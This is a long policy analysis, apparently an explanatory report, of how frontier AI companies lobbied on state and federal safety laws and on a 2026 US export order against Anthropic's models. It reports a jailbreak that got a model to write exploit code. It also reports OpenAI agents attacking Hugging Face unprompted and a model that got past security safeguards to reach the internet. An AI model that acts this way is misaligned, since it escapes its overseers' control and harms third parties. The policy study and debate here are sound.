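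OpenAI asked for a way around the state's requirements. On 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) urged Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The European code is demanding, and OpenAI had just announced that it would sign. The federal option was much weaker. OpenAI had already committed to testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, so it might have qualified at once. The main point of SB 53 was publication, which such an agreement need not require.

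Lehane also repeated his March argument about China, writing that Chinese companies "will benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race with California's aerospace industry held back by such rules. But he also wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If OpenAI was going to meet those requirements anyway, California's version would have added some duplicate paperwork and perhaps some legal risk. That is a fair reason to harmonise the rules, but it doesn't show that the race with China depended on them. SB 53 as signed imposes no waiting period. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, as part of the technical document that companies usually publish then.

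SB 53 gave OpenAI part of what it wanted by letting California's emergency services office accept a federal rule in place of the state's, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. Tech Policy Press reported that after the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

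The Chamber of Progress had opposed the bill, and TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had opposed it unless legislators amended it. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Members don't always agree with their trade group, but membership lets a company benefit from lobbying without signing a letter of its own.

### Preemption and election money

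The companies could also seek federal preemption, as OpenAI had done in March 2025. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who favours it, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that Congress could either set federal standards for frontier models or just stop the states from setting their own.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times article in June and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to draft a federal framework for Congress, but it could not repeal a state law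 by itself.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law while calling for federal legislation. Anthropic thus accepted a 72-hour deadline, though in 2024 it had asked California to replace one with a 15-day deadline.

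Industry money went into elections on both sides of this dispute. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours a single national framework over state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In November it chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Meta set up its own political committees with company money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

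Anthropic's and Meta's payments are evidence of company policy. Brockman's payment is evidence of what one senior executive wanted, but it doesn't show that OpenAI itself opposed the RAISE Act. Still, OpenAI's support for the law is less reassuring because its president was helping to fund a campaign against the law's sponsor.

### How far each company resisted

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
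|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for major changes on 23 July; said on 21 August that benefits "likely" exceeded costs | Endorsed it on 8 September |
| OpenAI | Opposed it on 21 August | Asked on 11 August for other frameworks to count as compliance; welcomed the law after it was signed |
| Google | Opposed it | Not named in the committee's summary; belongs to a trade group that sought amendments |
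| Meta | Opposed it in June | Called it "a positive step" after it was signed; belongs to the same trade group |
| xAI | Musk said on 26 August that California should "probably pass" it | Not named in the committee's summary |

"Resistance to binding rules" describes Google and Meta well in 2024, but not Musk's position on SB 1047, the only one of these bills on which he clearly took a side. Meta later praised SB 53, after it had become law, and the law required little beyond what the company had already promised. Meta's spending on elections also makes it hard to see that praise as a change of mind.

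OpenAI resisted SB 1047 outright, and in August 2025 it tried to replace California's duties with others, at least one of which was voluntary. It defended both positions by saying that frontier models need national rules. That would be a consistent principle, and it fits Altman's 2023 request for a federal licensing agency. But the company did not name, in either letter to California, a federal duty to test a model or delay its release that it was ready to accept. "Resistance" is therefore a fair description of its conduct until at least August 2025. Its support for New York's RAISE Act that December was a real but modest change, since that law also deals mainly with disclosure.

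Anthropic's record is the most favorable to binding rules, but it also helped to weaken the strictest of these bills. It argued in 2024 that the state should mostly wait for actual harm before punishing a developer, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Six months later Amodei asked Washington for strict chip controls on China, which apply long before any harm occurs and also rest on uncertain forecasts. Anthropic could answer that officials can count chips without knowing how to make a model safe, while a good safety standard depends on good safety science. That explains why it would object to detailed tests written by the state. It is a weaker reason to give up the state's power to stop a release that a company's own tests had shown to be dangerous, because the state would not need to invent a test to enforce that limit.

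## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's own models

In June 2026 a federal order kept a frontier model from its users, which no state law had yet done. The model belonged to Anthropic, the developer that had pressed hardest for export controls on chips. On Tuesday 9 June the company released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software against attack. By Friday night, because of the order, no customer could use either version.

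### A private letter about foreign users

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter required Amodei to get a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

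Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. Exporters can usually tell from published rules whether they need a licence. But BIS can also inform one company, confidentially and in writing, that a particular export now requires one, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Officials don't have to publish a rule first or give the company time to prepare. Nvidia received such letters about its chips in 2022 and 2025.

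The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, under the "deemed export" doctrine. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a German engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Germany. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from this doctrine because it worried about the effect on American business.

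Lutnick applied the doctrine to the use of a model, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian in Toronto or a Canadian visiting Chicago. It also needed one for its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

### What prompted the order

Researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the administration the day before the order. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the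 model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

Anthropic disputed the importance of the discovery. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests are right, keeping Fable from foreigners did nothing to deny China this particular ability.

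Outsiders gave Anthropic some support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported. Anthropic also says government researchers tested its safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic made the comparison between models itself. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thought the company was probably right this time, but warned that some developer would one day call a model safe and be "very, very wrong".

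The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. This is consistent with the official's account if the request to pause came after Amazon's report. The government's complaint, described by thezvi, that Anthropic responded with a "lack of seriousness" also suggests this sequence.

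### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

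Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, quickly report serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic made these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. None of the commitments obliges Anthropic to hold back a model that officials consider unsafe.

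OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. The government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and it agreed. In its 26 June announcement, OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and the best path to a broad release within weeks. It had just seen what happened to a competitor that reportedly refused such a request, so its agreement is weak evidence of what it would have done without the threat. The request suggests that officials were worried about more than one company's models.

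Other developers responded mainly by working on standards. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's version would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's discovery would score low for the first of these if weaker models can do the same work. That may be the correct result, but it also suits the company that drafted the scale. Meta remained the only major American developer without an agreement to share models with the government for review, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*

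### The order beside the chip controls

| | Chip controls on China | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Mostly published rules on goods that cross a border | A letter to one company, resting on a disputed definition of "export" |
| Notice | Often weeks or months, though Nvidia also received letters | None |
| Evidence | Measurable properties of chips, and forecasts of military use | A report from another company, which officials described to Anthropic orally |
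| Main cost | Nvidia's sales and Chinese developers' compute | Anthropic's best product and its customers' access to it |

Lutnick cited both a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence agencies. The regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, so it was an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of the regulation "without precedent".

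A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as an export. The user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. BIS's November rule on rented computing avoids some of this difficulty because it requires a licence for the chips themselves.

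Commerce could argue that access amounts to an export because foreigners can use it for distillation, and cite Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June.

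The order was also a sharp change in policy. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and explicitly avoided licences. The administration was still permitting some chip sales to China. McGuire, who favours regulating AI, called it "insane" that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let China get the chips used to make them.

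Anthropic has not asked for the same procedural protection for Nvidia. In March 2025 it urged the administration to control H20 chips, and officials did so by letter the next month. In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei again called for tighter chip controls but proposed no safeguard against arbitrary decisions about chips. Some of this difference is reasonable, because officials can measure a chip's performance against a published limit, while the danger of a jailbreak depends on tests that experts may dispute. But an American company that loses a market overnight has much the same complaint about short notice, whether it sells chips or models.

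### What Anthropic objected to

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. Lutnick used such a power only days later. Under Amodei's proposal, officials would have to rely on an outside assessment and could act only on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The law would also have to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

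Lutnick's order met part of this description because it reversed a release over a cyber risk. But no statute set out the power, no independent assessor had examined the evidence, and no published standard defined how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify such an order. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models and had put the company on a national security blacklist. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, but a fair process would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the order a use of a "kill switch" without rules, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

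Most of Anthropic's objections on the night of the order concerned this process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and did not claim a right to release whatever it liked.

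Anthropic also objected to the standard of danger, arguing that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Applied across the industry, it said, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments." This objection is harder to accept on the company's word. Anthropic concedes that perfect safeguards are probably impossible and that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. An official who took its warnings about Mythos seriously could reasonably conclude that nobody should sell such a model to the public yet. The prospect of stopping every developer is a decisive reason to reject the standard only if the danger is tolerable. Anthropic believed it was, because it thought Fable's layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to that of models already on sale.

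Jack Clark kept asking for outside limits while the models were offline. He told Reason that he did not think the industry could regulate itself. On 18 June he said that AI "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", and that Anthropic wanted to help build one (The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026)). He described the brake as an option to pause AI research in future, which he could support without accepting that the order on Fable was justified.

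Critics said that Anthropic had brought the ban on itself by warning so often. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports a Financial Times analysis that found about 5 in every 1,000 words from the company and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. The count doesn't show that the words caused the order, and it combines warnings with comments on policy. But if Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to advertise its models, it was taking a commercial risk. The order came weeks after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

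Anthropic's compliance with the order is weak evidence that it would accept limits willingly, since refusing would have exposed it to prosecution. Legion makes the same point in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, saying that Anthropic acted "under threat of enforcement consequences". Anthropic's request on 30 June for strong rules "applied equally" to all frontier developers is stronger evidence, because it could have asked only for less interference. But Anthropic had been singled out, so it also had a commercial reason to want its competitors under the same rule.

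The order could not show whether Anthropic would accept a block that met Amodei's conditions. The closest evidence is officials' account that they requested a pause before sending the letter. Anthropic had chosen not to release an earlier Mythos model widely, so it was capable of waiting. If it refused to wait a few weeks for the government to secure its systems, that counts against it, but how much depends on what officials had shown the company by then. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic said they had given it only "verbal evidence".

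## Offers to be bound in 2026

Anthropic loosened a limit on itself early in 2026. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for training and releasing models, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

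The reason for the condition is that stopping may do little good if a less careful company reaches the same point a few weeks later. But it makes a pause unlikely. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, Anthropic would almost never have to stop. And if every developer adopted the same condition, only the leading developer could ever have to stop.

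Amodei defended flexible safety policies in a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June essay. He wrote that if a company sets itself a fixed list of requirements, items that matter very little are likely to take up 95 per cent of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. This is a good reason to revise the tests a model must pass, but it doesn't explain why a pause should depend on competitors. In the same essay, he also asked for a law that Anthropic could not revise.

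### Testing on the model of aviation

Amodei's model for the law was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them. Developers would have to submit any model above a compute threshold to a qualified outside tester, who would check it for the four dangers he had named, from cyberattacks to automated AI research. The tester could be a government agency or, under an approach he called "regulatory markets", one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, officials could block or reverse the release. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

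The proposal would have bound Anthropic and every other developer above the threshold, but only after Congress acted. It covered the release of models and gave no one the power to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using one internally.

Amodei said he had not asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 he could not tell what form the risks would take, and he feared that a law would impose pointless work and miss the real dangers. He had therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, proved good enough at finding software flaws to threaten banks and infrastructure. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules than those he was now asking for.

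To deal with China, Amodei's essay also proposed that democracies share chips and chipmaking machines among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Other countries could join the coalition if they met its standards, which included rejecting AI-powered repression. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published by The Decoder, called the plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Amodei was asking officials to tighten existing controls on China, while the limits on Anthropic needed a new statute. But he asked for both at once, which OpenAI had not done in its March 2025 letter.

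### The employees' letter and the September essay

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. This request sets no limit on the signatories' own employers while those tools are being developed.

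Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that it might be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad afterwards. They argued that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and weaker methods to steal.

Amodei adopted the employees' phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons, both from that summer. AI had begun to advance much faster because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take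 over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He wrote that studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models were capable enough to deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study these faults directly. He believed an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

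His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

The first step was to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for any competitor and called on governments to require it of the others.

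In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei said some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. This step would bind Anthropic only if others joined.

The third was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China's. It would bind everyone, but Amodei acknowledged that it might be hard to check whether the other side was complying.

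Anthropic's only immediate commitment in the plan was therefore to inspection. Evaluators can show that a company has broken a promise, and rivals are unlikely to agree to slow down without that check. But the tasks Amodei gave evaluators do not include stopping a training run.

### Beijing and Washington reply

Amodei did not want a slowdown to let China catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These limits would not depend on reaching the agreement in his third step.

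Beijing rejected the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping and quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some force, because if China accepted a limit on the pace of progress while the United States kept it short of chips, it would be agreeing to stay behind. But if the plan were meant only to contain China, there would be no reason to slow American companies down too, and the complaint does not address the danger that Amodei said both countries faced.

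President Trump also refused. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto, who concluded that a slowdown was not going to happen. Amodei's second and third steps needed the US government's help, so Trump's refusal left Anthropic with only the first. But later that month, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Altman and Hassabis expressed support, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and that Musk named no policy. Musk's company had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

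On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It matters as evidence mainly because Meta and xAI, which had promised less than Anthropic or OpenAI, publicly agreed that outsiders should check their work.

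### OpenAI's pledges and pauses

Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. This was a large change from March 2025, when it had asked for voluntary testing and relief from state laws. It came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. An obvious commercial motive was to make competitors share the burden of rules that OpenAI now looked likely to face anyway.

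The company also interrupted its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models, according to Axios. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI later said that this had a "real competitive cost", but gave no figure, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

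OpenAI made these pauses without waiting for other companies to do the same. But they followed security failures, after which any careful business would have stopped. They show that OpenAI will halt work when it loses control of a model, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would accept a limit before anything has gone wrong.

OpenAI proposed such a limit on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued that developers should limit how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) exceeds human ability. They thought even a system that shared human values might slip out of control if people could no longer understand it. Developers would raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before crossing each threshold, they would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient.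 The first threshold would depend mainly on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives the actual next word an average probability of one in ten (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures, although competitors could learn from them how fast it was improving.

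Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* sets out the weaknesses of this measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable.

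A larger gap in the proposal is that it relies on an agreement among developers and gives governments no particular role. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it without permission. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would "matter a lot". It is meant for all frontier developers but would bind only those that agreed to it, and OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards. In September, OpenAI had called for national rules, which a government could at least enforce.

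### Five principles for a law

Amodei published his second essay on the same day, a few hours before OpenAI's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents.
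2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside testers with a government licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's release, its training or its internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give outside evaluators the access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September.
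4. **A speed limit on AI building AI.** A developer that had trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing by capability.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on compute, but he proposed no values for the thresholds.

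The second principle goes well beyond the June proposal, which covered only models intended for public release. If AI speeds up AI research, the danger can grow inside a company before it releases anything, so a rule on release would come too late. Amodei was now asking for a power that could stop Anthropic's own research.

The speed limit is the most novel of the five. A company can immediately use a new model to write code and plan experiments for the next one. If each generation shortens the development of the one after it, the intervals could shrink until nobody has time to study one model before the next arrives. A fixed wait sets a minimum interval. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four large steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The rule doesn't limit the size of each step, though, and a company might avoid it by making many small improvements,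 none of which counts as "much more capable". Regulators would need a good measure of capability to prevent this, which may be why Amodei welcomed OpenAI's work on perplexity.

Amodei also disagreed with OpenAI's 2025 letter on two points. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he said that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. In the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic had wanted the state to rely largely on liability after a disaster, but it now wanted both liability and prior restraint.

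thezvi supported most of this, but doubted that the first two principles would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He expected that Meta or xAI could write risk reports that satisfied the law and revealed little, and noted that Anthropic itself had written one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own policy separately. He also thought that evaluators at the leading companies were not getting the full access the companies had promised in September, because it was costly and exposed trade secrets. If he is right, the commitment that needed nobody else's agreement had weakened within three months.

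Amodei wrote that a pause in AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That reason is an objection to pausing alone. thezvi also pressed him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely, suggest that he would not. But he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

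Alongside the domestic rules, Amodei still wanted chip controls, restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, and the passage of three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The second request was already partly met, since BIS's rule on remote access had taken effect on 19 November, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. By repealing the diffusion rule, the same rule also removed an export control on American developers, which had covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. At the end of November, limits on China were in force, while the ones Amodei sought for American developers were still an outline on his website.

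### What Anthropic did without waiting

Anthropic also chose on its own to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next models from November to January. It said that it needed at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would wait longer if dissatisfied with its progress. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

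Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company may still use the model for security and safety research during that time, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose.

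Outsiders cannot easily judge how far the six-week delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, Anthropic gave up about 12 to 23 per cent of the American lead, if Chinese developers kept their pace. The loss was probably smaller, because small-scale research continued. But the delay was voluntary, and probably much longer than any that SB 1047's audits and legal work would have caused a company of Anthropic's size.

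Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and some launches were delayed. It still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models after September and said they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it. Amodei described his company's measures as experiments, so Anthropic can end them as freely as it dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

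| Measure in 2026 | Whom it binds | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Pause under Anthropic's scaling policy, February | Anthropic | A significant lead over competitors |
| Outside testing and power to block release, June | All developers above a compute threshold | An act of Congress |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Nothing at these two; a law or a promise at the others |
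| Shared standards and limits on pace, September | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Each other's agreement and government support |
| Global coordination, September | Everyone | Agreement with China and a way to verify it |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | OpenAI | Nothing |
| White House accord, September | Its six corporate signatories, without legal force | Nothing |
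| The five principles, November | All frontier developers under US law | An act of Congress |
| Six-week delay and 14-day wait, November | Anthropic | Nothing |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November | Developers that agree to them | An agreement on thresholds |

Most of the measures that would limit a whole industry depend on someone else acting first. That alone is no sign of bad faith, since no company can pass a law or sign a treaty. But it means the companies could make these offers while giving up little, so the measures they took without waiting for anyone else are better evidence of what they were prepared to sacrifice.

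### The lead, the stock market and the new evidence

Critics had reason to distrust the timing, because Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of their American rivals and a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve that order. Amodei came close to acknowledging this in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. He meant to reassure developers, but a company in third place could take this to mean that it would stay there.

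The second reason was money. Anthropic filed a draft prospectus in early June, the month Amodei proposed aviation-style testing, and OpenAI was also moving towards a listing. Alberto mentions that the September essay can be read as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", since investors who are warned that a product is dangerously powerful also learn that it is powerful. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay.

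The marketing theory explains the warnings better than it explains the delay. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the offering, when Anthropic no longer needed to attract buyers for it, and he asked for stricter rules than he had before. He could not have known that the shares would rise. The rise may also have had little to do with safety. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it wrote using Claude, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell as investors noticed. Still, Anthropic had just raised $81 billion and could afford a six-week delay, and investors had little reason to complain of surprise, because the company had warned them repeatedly that it would have to balance safety against profit.

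Amodei answered the charge of convenient timing by saying that the danger had changed, and there is good evidence for this. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speedup came from AI's help. Anthropic had invited METR in, but the finding was uncomfortable for a company about to sell shares on its reputation for caution. At the doubled pace, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

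New evidence explains the timing of the September essay well, since both of Amodei's reasons dated from that summer. It explains less completely why OpenAI went from requesting voluntary testing in 2025 to calling for mandatory rules. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that powerful models needed licences, so he already thought the risk was serious before the events of 2026. Between OpenAI's two requests, the danger had changed, and the company's own agents had become the best-known example of it.

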